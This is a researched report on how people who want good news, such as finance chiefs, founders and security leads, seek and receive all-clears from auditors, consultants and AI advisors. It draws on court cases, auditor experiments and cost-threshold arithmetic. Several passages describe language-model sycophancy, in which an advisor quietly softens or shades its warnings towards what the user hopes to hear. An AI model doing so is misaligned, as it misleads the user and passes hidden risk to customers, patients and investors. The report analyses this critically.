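# Reassurance-seeking users in professional decision support: security, compliance and audit

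## Who is the reassurance-seeking user, and how much alarm is the right amount?

A reassurance-seeking user is someone who asks for an assessment and benefits if the answer is that things are fine. Such users are common in security, compliance and audit, because reviewers in these fields look for problems that the organisation under examination would rather not have, and the person asking often works for that organisation. The assessment may come from a colleague, a consultant, a scanning tool or, increasingly, a large language model. A reviewer who finds no problem gives an all-clear, and if there was a problem, that all-clear is a miss. Nobody can avoid every miss without also raising many needless warnings, so reviewers have to decide how many needless warnings they would accept to avoid one miss.

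Language models already do some of this work. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who monitor computer networks for attacks at 17 organisations. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had a language model handle part of incident response, such as alerts about an account that logs in from two distant places within an impossibly short time. Most interviewees still did not want a model to make the core decisions, such as whether an incident is real.

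### Three people who would like good news

In February 2022 a criminal group known as Quantum broke into the computers of Medlab, an Australian pathology business, and left a ransom note threatening to publish its data. Australian Clinical Labs had bought Medlab's assets two months earlier and was still merging the two computer systems. It asked its outside security firm to investigate and advise. That evening the firm replied that the threat was "merely a scare tactic" and suggested a statement that no data had been lost. By 21 March the company had decided, on the firm's advice, that it had no breach to report. It then told the government's cyber security centre and its own board that it had seen no sign of stolen data. In June, 86 gigabytes of Medlab data appeared on the dark web, including personal and health information of more than 223,000 people. The company admitted these facts, which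 are set out in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)* (2025).

The people who asked were the company's technical managers. The company stood to gain from an all-clear, because without a breach it would not have to notify the regulator or write to patients. The consequences of missing a breach fell on the patients, and Medlab's business included fertility assessments and tests for sexually transmitted diseases. The company eventually bore some of the consequences too, paying A$5.8 million in civil penalties. These were the first under Australia's Privacy Act, according to the privacy regulator's announcement, OAIC's *Australian Clinical Labs ordered to pay penalties in relation to Medlab Pathology*.

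Now suppose that a finance chief is closing the year's accounts with a warehouse of last season's coats on the books at $10 million. The auditor thinks that $3 million of this will never come back in sales. The finance chief's own estimate is $1 million, so the finance chief pastes the sales figures into an AI assistant and asks whether $1 million is reasonable. A yes protects the year's profit and perhaps a bonus. The auditor gains a little from it too, because a long quarrel with a client eats up hours and may cost next year's contract. If the yes is wrong, the investors and lenders who trusted the accounts pay for it, and none of them is in the conversation. (The finance chief may of course be right. Auditors do get estimates wrong, and a person with a stake in the answer can still have the better evidence.)

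A founder who sells software to other companies has a more immediate problem, because the customer wants to see a certificate before signing. The usual one in the United States is SOC 2, an independent accountant's report on how a company controls matters such as security and confidentiality. *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals* (Constantin, 2026) describes billboards that a compliance vendor put up during New York's Tech Week to tell founders they were losing sales because they lacked a SOC 2 report. The vendor sells compliance services, so its account of how many deals fail this way should be discounted somewhat, but founders feel enough pressure to support an industry of firms that promise the paperwork fast.

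LiteLLM, whose software gives developers a single connection to more than 100 AI models, advertised a SOC 2 report and a certificate under ISO 27001, an international security standard. TechInformed cites a press report that Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, had handled LiteLLM's certification. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, deepdelver, in *Delve*, accused the start-up of making up evidence for its clients and using auditors who signed whatever they received. Delve denies this and says that independent licensed auditors issue the reports. That same month, attackers slipped password-stealing code into two releases of LiteLLM's software. LiteLLM traced the break-in to a compromised security scanner in its release process, so the episode doesn't prove that the certificates were bad. It does show that the founder who asks whether the company passes gets the sale, while the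 customers who install the software lose their passwords if something is wrong with it.

A founder can also lose out. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that if certificates turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable. LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, has since announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company will go through certification again with another vendor and is looking for independent auditors.

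The user is seldom the only interested party, meaning anyone whose money, career or workload depends on the verdict. Examples include an auditor who wants to finish for the day and a security analyst with four hundred alerts still in the queue. Having a stake does not imply bad faith. The Australian court, for example, accepted that the company's breaches of the law were not deliberate.

### Three ways to a wrong all-clear

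A user can reach a wrong all-clear without any advisor. For example, a finance chief might see a recovery in three months of coat sales that a stranger would attribute to a clearance discount. An accurate report may not help, because the user will read it as leniently as the sales figures.

In other cases the evidence calls for a warning, but the advisor works out what the user hopes to hear and softens the answer. A human consultant may do this to protect a fee. A language model has no fee to protect, but it may still show sycophancy, a tendency to shift its answer towards what the user believes or wants without any evidence for the shift.

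The advisor can also be wrong without trying to please anyone, and the user can accept the error without checking it. When the advisor is a machine, psychologists call this automation bias, meaning that people rely on the automated aid instead of checking for themselves.

The Medlab case fits this last description best. The court found that the security firm had monitored only 3 of at least 127 affected computers and had not studied how the Quantum group usually behaves. The firm had checked only one firewall log, about four hours after someone first downloaded the ransom demand. Medlab's firewalls kept only one hour of activity, so the log can hardly have covered the theft. Because Australian Clinical Labs knew how little the firm had examined, the court held that the company acted unreasonably in relying on the firm's advice alone.

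The firm was not a party to the case, and its email does not settle whether it also leaned towards what its client wanted to hear. An honest optimist would have written the same sentence as a flatterer. To tell which the firm was, we would need to know what it would have written on the same evidence for a different client, such as the regulator. We can't make that comparison for February 2022, but researchers can make it in experiments by holding the evidence fixed and changing only who is asking and what they want.

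Honest errors, flattery and skipped warnings need different remedies. A better-informed advisor makes fewer honest errors but may flatter as much as before. An advisor that never flatters does not protect a user who skips its warnings. The user's own checks can catch both honest errors and flattery, but only if the user checks with an open mind, which is harder for someone who wants good news. The failures also add up. If an advisor honestly overlooks 20 of 100 real problems and the user's checks find half of those, 10 get through. If the user stops checking, 20 get through. If the advisor also starts to shade its answers, without telling a lie that would stand out in any single case, and lets another 10 pass, the total is 30.

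### Misses, false alarms and the willingness to speak up

A reviewer's decision to flag or pass an item has four possible outcomes, for which *Beyond detection rate*, an introduction to the psychology of detection, uses the standard names. The two correct outcomes are a hit, which is a warning about a real problem, and a correct rejection, which is an all-clear for something that is in order. The two errors are a miss, which is an all-clear for something that has a real problem, and a false alarm, which is a warning about something that is in order.

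Two rates describe how often the errors happen. Recall is the share of real problems that the reviewer flags, so a reviewer with a recall of 95% misses 5 problems in every 100. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. A false-positive rate of 5% means that the reviewer flags 5 of every 100 sound items, though people often misread it as the share of warnings that are wrong. If nearly everything under review is sound, most of the warnings can be wrong even at that rate.

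Some false alarms do much more harm than others. One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues was not very concerned about a system locking an innocent person's account, because an administrator can unlock it the next day. Others worried about warnings that interrupt a customer's legitimate business and drive the customer away. The interviewees said conventional security work suffers mainly from floods of false alarms, but as people hand more of it to language models, they expect the trouble to come from misses, because they expect analysts to rely on the models too much. This forecast comes from 25 people, most of them in Western Europe, who had volunteered to talk about language models, so it is evidence of what practitioners worry about rather than how often misses occur.

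A reviewer may miss a problem because they cannot tell good from bad, or because they can and suspect a problem but want more certainty before speaking up. The alarm threshold is how likely a problem must seem before the reviewer flags it. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that psychologists distinguish the ability to tell good from bad, called sensitivity, from the tendency to flag problems, called bias, and that in their experiments the threshold, which they call the criterion, moves with the rewards and penalties on offer.

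Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Reducing both requires a better ability to tell good from bad. A security manager in the interviews complained that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as theft, since both involve large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. A higher threshold would have silenced the warnings about backups, but also any warning about a thief who worked at the same hour. The model needed the backup schedule to distinguish between them.

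The opposite fault, enough knowledge but too little willingness, shows up in medicine. In an earlier test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, a consumer service called ChatGPT Health recognised only 48% of clear emergencies and needlessly sent about 10% of the other patients to an emergency department. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used 576 of the same written cases, 64 of them emergencies, to test whether the model lacked medical knowledge. They asked several models, including the one the service reportedly ran on, for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation. Given one emergency and one ordinary case at random, every model would assign the higher probability to the emergency 95 to 99% of the time.

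So the model largely had the information it needed to identify emergencies. When the researchers told it that a missed emergency is five or ten times as serious as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. They could not rebuild the original service exactly, because its instructions are not public. The service also caught fewer emergencies than the model's probabilities should have allowed at that rate of needless referrals, so a high referral threshold explains much of the failure but not all of it.

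### Where to set the threshold

How likely a problem should seem before the advisor flags it depends on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a missed problem. "More likely than not" is usually the wrong threshold.

Call the cost of a false alarm C_false and the cost of a miss C_miss, and let p be the probability that the item has a real problem. If the advisor flags the item, the flag is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_false. If the advisor passes the item, that is a mistake with probability p, and the expected cost is p × C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

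p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false.

Collecting the terms with p on one side gives the rule: flag when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a false alarm costs $500, roughly a day of somebody's time, and a miss costs $49,500, the threshold for flagging an item is a 1% chance of a problem (500 / 50,000). At that probability, both choices have an expected cost of $495, because a flag has a 99% chance of wasting $500 and an all-clear has a 1% chance of losing $49,500. An advisor who is 98% sure that the item is fine should therefore still flag it. Most people find this odd at first, and a user who hopes for good news will find it even odder.

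The standard statement of the rule in machine learning is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which gives the example of a bank that is right to refuse a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. The costs can be measured in money, wasted time or severity of illness, as long as both errors use the same unit, because only their ratio affects the threshold. Doctors had the idea much earlier. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) credits Ledley and Lusted (1959) and Pauker and Kassirer (1980) with the point that two patients with the same probability of disease can call for opposite treatment when the costs of error differ.

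The rule needs both the cost of acting unnecessarily and the cost of failing to act. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the case of a student who may drop out of university. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the university should step in when the probability of dropout is above 100 / 1,100, or about 9%. A second version omits the cost of unnecessary support and adds that the intervention takes about 45 minutes, which isn't enough information to set a threshold. A careful advisor can still report the probability, but it should say which cost is missing and leave the decision open. Most requests for reassurance look like this second version. A security lead who types "are we exposed?" has stated neither cost, so a plain yes or no depends on figures the advisor has assumed without saying so.

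### Ten thousand items, one hundred of them bad

The same costs can be used to choose between a strict reviewer and a lenient one. Suppose that 10,000 items, such as payments or access rights, come up for review and 100 of them have a real problem. The strict reviewer catches 95% of the problems and wrongly flags 5% of the sound items, while the lenient reviewer catches 70% and wrongly flags 1%. For comparison, the last column of the table shows what happens if every item is cleared without review.

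| | Strict | Lenient | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems caught | 95 | 70 | 0 |
| Misses | 5 | 30 | 100 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 | 0 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 41% | – |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 95.0% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Cost of misses at $49,500 each | $247,500 | $1,485,000 | $4,950,000 |
| Cost of false alarms at $500 each | $247,500 | $49,500 | $0 |
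| Total cost | $495,000 | $1,534,500 | $4,950,000 |

The strict reviewer costs about a third as much as the lenient one. The people who receive the warnings will think the opposite, because five out of six of the strict reviewer's flags turn up no problem. After a few weeks, somebody will complain about false alarms. The share of correct verdicts is even more misleading. It ranks the three reviewers from most to least costly, with the one who never opens a file first. That reviewer always says that all is well, which is usually correct when problems are rare.

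The misses are also hard to notice. The lenient reviewer gives 9,831 all-clears, of which 30 are wrong, about one in 328. A manager who spot-checks fifty of them will probably find no errors and conclude that the reviewer is reliable.

The lenient reviewer makes 25 more misses than the strict one but raises 396 fewer false alarms, which saves $198,000, or $7,920 per additional miss. If a miss costs less than that, the lenient reviewer is cheaper, and a manager who complains about needless warnings has a good case.

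The example assigns the same $500 cost to every false alarm, but in real work the four-hundredth in a week probably costs more than the first, because analysts who spend their days on false alarms are more likely to overlook a real attack. The threshold rule also assumes the advisor's probabilities are accurate. In the emergency study, Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models ranked the cases well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities, meaning that events rated at, say, 10% did not happen 10% of the time. Such an advisor can follow the rule exactly and still flag too much or too little.

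### Whose costs go into the formula

In all three opening cases, someone other than the user pays most of the $49,500, which has so far been treated as one person's cost.

Suppose the user pays for every false alarm, because the user's own staff have to investigate it, but bears only a tenth of the cost of each miss, or $4,950. Customers bear the rest. The user's threshold is then 500 / 5,450, or about 9% instead of 1%. The strict reviewer costs the user $272,250 and the lenient one $198,000, so the user saves $74,250 by choosing the lenient reviewer, but the user and customers together lose $1,039,500. The user can make this choice without misreading any evidence, because the user's calculation leaves out customers' losses.

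The founder's position can be more extreme. The simple rule assumes that correct verdicts cost nothing, but a correct warning can be expensive for the person who receives it. Elkan allows for this by giving each of the four outcomes its own cost. Write C_hit for the cost of a correct warning and C_ok for the cost of a correct all-clear. As long as each mistake costs more than the correct verdict in its place, the threshold becomes

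(C_false − C_ok) / ((C_false − C_ok) + (C_miss − C_hit)).

If a correct warning costs as much as a miss, or more, and a false alarm still costs more than a correct all-clear, the cheapest policy is never to flag anything. Put in some invented figures. Any warning, right or wrong, costs the founder a $50,000 sale. A miss costs the founder $5,000 in refunds and apologies and costs the customers $500,000. On the founder's own account a flag always costs $50,000 and silence never costs more than $5,000, so no probability justifies a flag, not even certainty. Once the customers' losses go in, a miss costs $505,000 and the threshold comes to 50,000 / 505,000, about 10%. (A founder who can fix the problem and keep the sale faces a much smaller C_hit, and with it a much smaller temptation.)

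Using only the customers' losses in the formula would be a mistake. They lose nothing when a false alarm delays a sale or locks an account, so the threshold would be zero and the advisor would flag everything.

The right amount of alarm depends on the evidence and on the costs of misses and false alarms, not on what the user hopes to hear. Calculation can't settle whose costs should count, because that is a question of values. Yamin and colleagues make this point about emergency care, where a crowded city hospital and an anxious parent may reasonably want different thresholds. Arguably, an advisor works for the person who hired it and should use that person's costs. This seems right when the user alone lives with the result, as when a company asks how well to protect information that matters only to itself. The argument is much weaker for an audit opinion or a security certificate, which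 exists so that outsiders can rely on it.

Legislation sometimes settles part of how much alarm is right. Australian privacy law, for example, sets two thresholds for a data breach. A company with reasonable grounds to suspect a serious breach must assess the matter and take all reasonable steps to finish within 30 days. A company with reasonable grounds to believe that one has happened must notify the regulator as soon as practicable. The lower threshold applies to the assessment, since an internal inquiry that finds nothing does far less harm than a needless public notice. In the Medlab case, the court held that the company had reasonable grounds to suspect a serious breach by 2 March 2022, five days after the ransom note, regardless of what its security firm had told it.

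## Do people with a stake in good news judge evidence more leniently?

People with a stake in good news generally do judge evidence more leniently, at least among auditors, the group researchers have studied most. This leniency can arise in several ways, which need different remedies even though the resulting all-clear looks the same. People who fear bad news may not look at the evidence, or they may look and sincerely read it too favorably. They may also read it correctly but report something else, because they benefit from doing so or because their boss told them to.

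### Not looking

The best-known evidence on avoidance comes from investors. In *The ostrich effect*, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) found that Scandinavian and American investors checked their accounts more often in rising markets than in flat or falling ones. This is odd on the standard economic view, because free information can't make a decision worse. In their model, looking at a loss makes it hurt more, so someone who already suspects bad news has a reason to put off looking at the details.

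The effect is moderate. Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Financial Attention*, found that logins to investment accounts fall by 9.5% after market declines. Investors with larger balances were more likely to look selectively, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The World Economic Forum's *What is the 'ostrich effect'* (2018) describes something similar in day-to-day banking. Economists matched logins to people's income, spending and balances, and concluded that the costs and benefits of looking could not explain when people looked. But Gherzi (2014) found that active online investors logged in more after daily falls as well as after rises.

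The login studies measure whether investors check their accounts, not how they judge bad figures once they see them. Columbia Business School notes that investors who stay logged out trade less after a downturn, which can save them from overreacting. A company that puts off a security test gets no such benefit, because delaying the test does not remove an intruder.

### The same accounts for two employers

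Motivated reasoning is psychologists' term for weighing evidence in a way that leads to the conclusion one wants. They call it self-serving bias when that conclusion favours one's own interests. Auditing is an obvious place to look for both, because the audited company usually pays the auditor. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, an early statement of this worry in MIT Sloan Management Review, drew on scandals such as the one at the American retailer Phar-Mor, where critics thought an auditor had grown too close to management. As with the Medlab case, though, we can't tell from a scandal what the same auditor would have signed for a different client.

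Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested this in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* with 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each auditor read five short cases on which American accounting rules gave no clear answer, such as whether a company should book revenue now or later. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor considering investing in the company. Those working for the company accepted its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

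The gap is statistically significant, but not by a wide margin. Nobody's fee depended on the answers, and the auditors had reasons to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. But because the cases had no right answer, the experiment can't show whether the company's auditors were too lenient or the investor's too strict. Some auditors may also have been acting out their assigned role without believing the answers they gave.

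Two further experiments by the same team added a benchmark and asked for a private opinion. Each used 112 volunteers recruited through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers, not through accounting firms. They worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and everyone read the same file about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the agents gave the researchers a valuation that neither client would see. An agent earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors.

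In the first of the two, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. When the researchers asked how far the role had moved their figures, the buyers' agents estimated about $130,000, but their figures were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the second, 57% of the agents bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% of the valuations were. The buyers and sellers themselves did no better when the researchers paid them for accuracy. Buyers privately valued the company at about $11 million and sellers at about $18 million.

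These people were giving up money, so most of them presumably believed their own figures. The bonus was only $3, and a larger one might have made them try harder, but people can't correct a figure by trying harder if they don't know which way it is wrong. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process moral seduction and argue that professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

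Agents on a flat fee gained nothing from a high or low price, yet their private valuations also leaned towards their client's side, and the researchers found no significant difference between them and agents whose pay rose with the client's result. Taking a side was apparently enough to sway their judgment. An agent who has just read a client's figure may also stick close to it, but the gap between the two sides remained after the researchers allowed for that. If this carries over to companies, a compliance officer with no bonus at risk could lean towards an all-clear simply from having spent the year speaking for the company.

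### Orders, advice and pressure from the client

A junior auditor can also approve a figure without believing it. Lord and DeZoort (2001), in *The impact of commitment and moral reasoning on auditors' responses*, tested this with staff auditors and an account that contained a material misstatement, an error large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. According to the literature review in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026), a partner's instruction raised the balance the auditors signed off. A peer's advice to accept the client's figure had no significant effect, even though the peer mentioned the risk of losing the client and how that might affect the auditor's career.

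The result for peers may not hold everywhere. In *Tekanan Pengaruh Sosial dalam Menjelaskan Hubungan Moral Reasoning*, Faisal ran an experiment with 92 Indonesian students on a professional accounting course. Pressure from peers and pressure from superiors each made the students more willing to sign off a misstated balance. Wang describes a test of 65 partners who review other partners' audits. Pressure to conform did not make them more likely to sign off, and those who felt more of it were less likely to. Experience may explain the difference, but the studies also differ in country and task.

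People who obey an order often know what they are doing. Davis, DeZoort and Kopp (2006), in *The Effect of Obedience Pressure and Perceived Responsibility*, put 77 management accountants under pressure from a superior to pad a budget against explicit company policy. Almost half did so, although most of the group recognised an ethical conflict. They could tell a sound budget from a padded one, so more training in spotting padding would not have helped.

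Clients can put pressure on auditors because they can take their business elsewhere. In *The Effects of Auditor Affinity for Client and Perceived Client Pressure*, Koch and Salterio (2017) compared how auditors respond when a client hints at this and when it says so openly. The participants were 144 German auditors with at least four years' experience of signing audit opinions, according to Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma*. In one version of the case, the client's managers asked the auditor to consider the proposed corrections in light of merger talks. In the other, they said that any further corrections should be waived and that the auditor's future work depended on the merger.

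Auditors who were openly threatened proposed smaller corrections, as did those who identified more closely with the client. But auditors who felt the pressure was too intense proposed larger ones. Koch and Salterio explain this by arguing that motivated reasoning moves people towards the answer they want only as long as they can regard it as reasonable. On their account, blatant pressure makes that hard for auditors who want to see themselves as professional. Koch and Salterio found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an earlier American experiment.

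On average the open threat worked, although the link between feeling more pressure and making larger corrections is sometimes taken to mean that heavy-handed clients defeat themselves. The researchers controlled what the client said, but not how intense each auditor found it. Auditors who already thought the accounts were bad may have felt more pressure for that reason, in which case the pressure did not cause the larger corrections. The auditors most at risk are probably those who never feel any pressure. "I've never met an auditor who wants to be bribed," Salterio told the business school, but many identify with the client's management.

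Research on auditor independence as a whole does not consistently show that a stake in good news makes auditors more lenient. Wang lists several experiments in which the wish to keep a client made auditors more lenient, and one in which strong competition for promotion made them more conservative towards an important client. According to Wang, a 2026 synthesis by Jenkins and colleagues found that the effects are mixed and depend on context. An earlier review by Church, Jenkins and colleagues set out to explain mixed findings from experiments and from archival studies, which use records of real audits. One likely reason for the mixed findings is that an important client brings large fees but also the risk of a large scandal, so the auditor's own interest can favour either leniency or caution.

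### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The experiments described so far used invented cases. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with real factories in Gujarat, India. From 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had to file an environmental audit every year. For each audit, a firm visited the plant three times, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the audit firm.

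The rules let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But hardly anyone trusted the reports, not even the regulator, which gave them only a cursory review. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

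With the regulator's help, the researchers moved a randomly chosen half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system for 2009 and 2010. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund began to tie pay to accuracy, giving the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter as little as 35,000.

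Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Even if every breach the auditors reported was real, they caught at most about one in eight. A suspicious 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Presumably a reading just under the limit attracts less attention than a very low one.

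Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported readings within the limits 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. The new system cut this excess by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained, since 39% of particulate readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Advance notice could innocently explain part of the original gap, since plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, whereas the back-checks were a surprise. But plants under the new system also knew the audit date, and their gap nearly closed. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the researchers found that the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so the new system did not simply attract more honest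 people.

Plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The way the regulator penalized plants probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was under one and a half times, so a truthful report carried a high risk of these penalties mainly for the worst polluters.

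The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus contributed, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also warn that over more than two years the back-checkers might start to collude with the auditors. They put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, and call both figures tentative.

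### Bias, obedience or a lie

Much of the false reporting by Gujarat's auditors was deliberate, including reports of readings they never took. The quick change in the same firms' reports fits that. The valuation experiments are the clearest case of sincere bias, because people's private judgments stayed wrong even when errors cost them money. In the budget study, people obeyed despite knowing better. Koch and Salterio's auditors are harder to classify. The researchers describe the auditors' behaviour as motivated reasoning, but an auditor who knew the correction was too small and wanted to keep the client would have given the same number.

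Reviewers who are deliberately lenient respond to money and the risk of getting caught, so it makes sense to change who pays them, repeat some of their work and punish false reports. Someone who knowingly follows a bad order needs a way to bypass the person who gave it, such as escalating to a senior colleague outside that chain of command.

Sincere bias is harder to correct. Moore and colleagues argue that heavier penalties would work only if people could see their own bias, and that a distant chance of prosecution has little influence on auditors compared with a client they meet every week. Management And Accounting Web summarises an article in which Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore doubt that disclosing conflicts of interest would help either, because investors can't judge how much to discount a conflicted opinion and auditors who have disclosed a conflict may become more biased. In the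 experiment with the Big Four auditors, Moore and colleagues varied whether auditors worked out their own answer before or after considering the client's, and the order made no significant difference.

Two parts of the Gujarat reform should help whether an auditor misreports deliberately or believes the wrong reading. An auditor whom the client didn't choose has less reason to lie and less attachment to the client, and a back-check exposes the error in either case. But a back-check only works when there is something to measure, such as a factory's drain that a second team can sample again. Nobody can measure today what last season's coats will eventually sell for. For such estimates, the best available check is probably a second opinion from someone who has neither met the client nor seen its figure.

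### Security staff judging their own defences

There is little comparable evidence on security staff. None of these experiments tested them, and the interviews by Thurner and colleagues did not compare how analysts with different interests judge the same evidence. There is some reason to expect similar leniency, because a security manager who chose the defences and then rates them is in much the same position as the sellers who privately overvalued their own company. But a manager who wants a bigger budget gains from bad news, so a manager's interests don't always favour an all-clear.

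Both designs would be easy to adapt. Researchers could give security staff identical logs and tell half that the logs come from their own network and half that they come from a supplier's. A company could run a version of the Gujarat back-check by hiring outside testers to attack a random fifth of the systems its own team had passed, without telling the team which ones. The results for auditors justify checking a security team's all-clears, but until someone runs such tests, we won't know how many are wrong.

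## Do professionals accept an AI's all-clear more readily than its warning?

Professionals may accept an AI's all-clear more readily than its warning, but nobody has measured this directly, and the closest results conflict. Auditors gave less weight to a warning from an AI than to the same warning from human specialists. Teachers deferred to an AI more than to a colleague when the marks were too harsh, but not when they were too lenient.

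The answer matters because a second opinion only helps if the recipient takes it seriously even when it is unwelcome and is a little skeptical when it is convenient. Estimates of things that are hard to measure need second opinions, and an AI looks like a good source because it has no relationship with the client and no contract to lose.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice from an automated aid (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it (an error of omission).

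Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some volunteers in a simulated flight task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect, while others had only their instruments. Those with the aid missed events that it had not announced. They also followed its recommendations when these contradicted their training and instruments they knew to be accurate. The volunteers without an aid did better on the monitoring part of the task.

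Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attribute such errors to mental shortcuts. In their account, as summarised in *Computer Says No* (2021), people follow the recommendation instead of looking for information. People who feel accountable for a decision look at more of the evidence and rely less on the aid. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), complex tasks and time pressure make over-reliance worse, and both are normal in an audit or a security team.

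When a user hopes the AI will find no problems, missed problems are a bigger danger than false alarms. A false alarm usually gets checked, because somebody has to act on it and the user wants to find a reason it is wrong. A wrong all-clear requires no action, so nothing prompts the user to look for the error.

Even a user with no stake in the outcome would mostly check the warnings. For the strict reviewer in the earlier example, checking every all-clear would take sixteen times as much work as checking every flag and would find only five misses. This gives a user who would rather not look a respectable excuse for skipping the all-clears, and a manager who sees only the hours spent will probably agree.

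### How far people follow a machine

Professionals can rely heavily on an AI's suggestions, even when they are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers graded 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. The review warns against applying these figures to practice because the researchers made up the suggestions instead of using a real product.

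The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. The extra work nearly always favours an all-clear over a warning, because a user can accept an all-clear with a click but must investigate to overturn it. Relying on AI may also weaken people's ability to notice errors. The report cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without help was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced.

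People can also trust machines too little. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to discount advice from a computer more than the same advice from a person. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, reviews research in which a stock forecast influenced people more when they thought it came from a human. In another experiment, people still preferred their own predictions after seeing that the algorithm's were more accurate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that the type of task and the level of automation indicate whether people will trust a machine too much or too little. In auditing, the content of the advice may also matter, because some advice is much more convenient than other advice.

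### A sophisticated tool and a partner who wants less scepticism

Koreff and Perreault (2022), in *Is sophistication always better?*, tested how a tool's reputation combines with a boss's wishes. Their case involved goodwill, the part of a takeover price that exceeds the value of the acquired company's identifiable assets. A company must write goodwill down, which reduces its profit, if the business it bought is no longer worth enough to support it.

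Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes a study in which 84 external auditors gave a preliminary view of whether a client had valued a business unit reasonably. The client's managers had concluded that no write-down was necessary, but the researchers had planted errors and inconsistencies in the managers' assumptions that made the unit look more valuable than it was. Some auditors read that the partner in charge thought earlier audits had been too sceptical, and others read that the partner thought they had not been sceptical enough. The researchers also described the auditors' data analytics tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market.

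Auditors whose partner wanted less scepticism gave too much weight to evidence for the client's valuation when they believed the tool was sophisticated, but not when Koreff and Perreault described the same tool as less sophisticated. Among auditors whose partner wanted more scepticism, the tool's perceived sophistication made no difference. Koreff and Perreault attribute this lack of effect to the auditors' sensitivity to loss, which outweighed their opinion of the tool.

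The partner gave auditors a reason to be lenient, and the impressive tool seems to have made leniency feel safer. The tool alone did not make them lenient. The researchers' explanation is that auditors with the better tool expected the partner to rate them more highly for reaching the conclusion the client preferred. If that is right, some of them were lenient to help their careers and may not have trusted the tool any more than their colleagues did.

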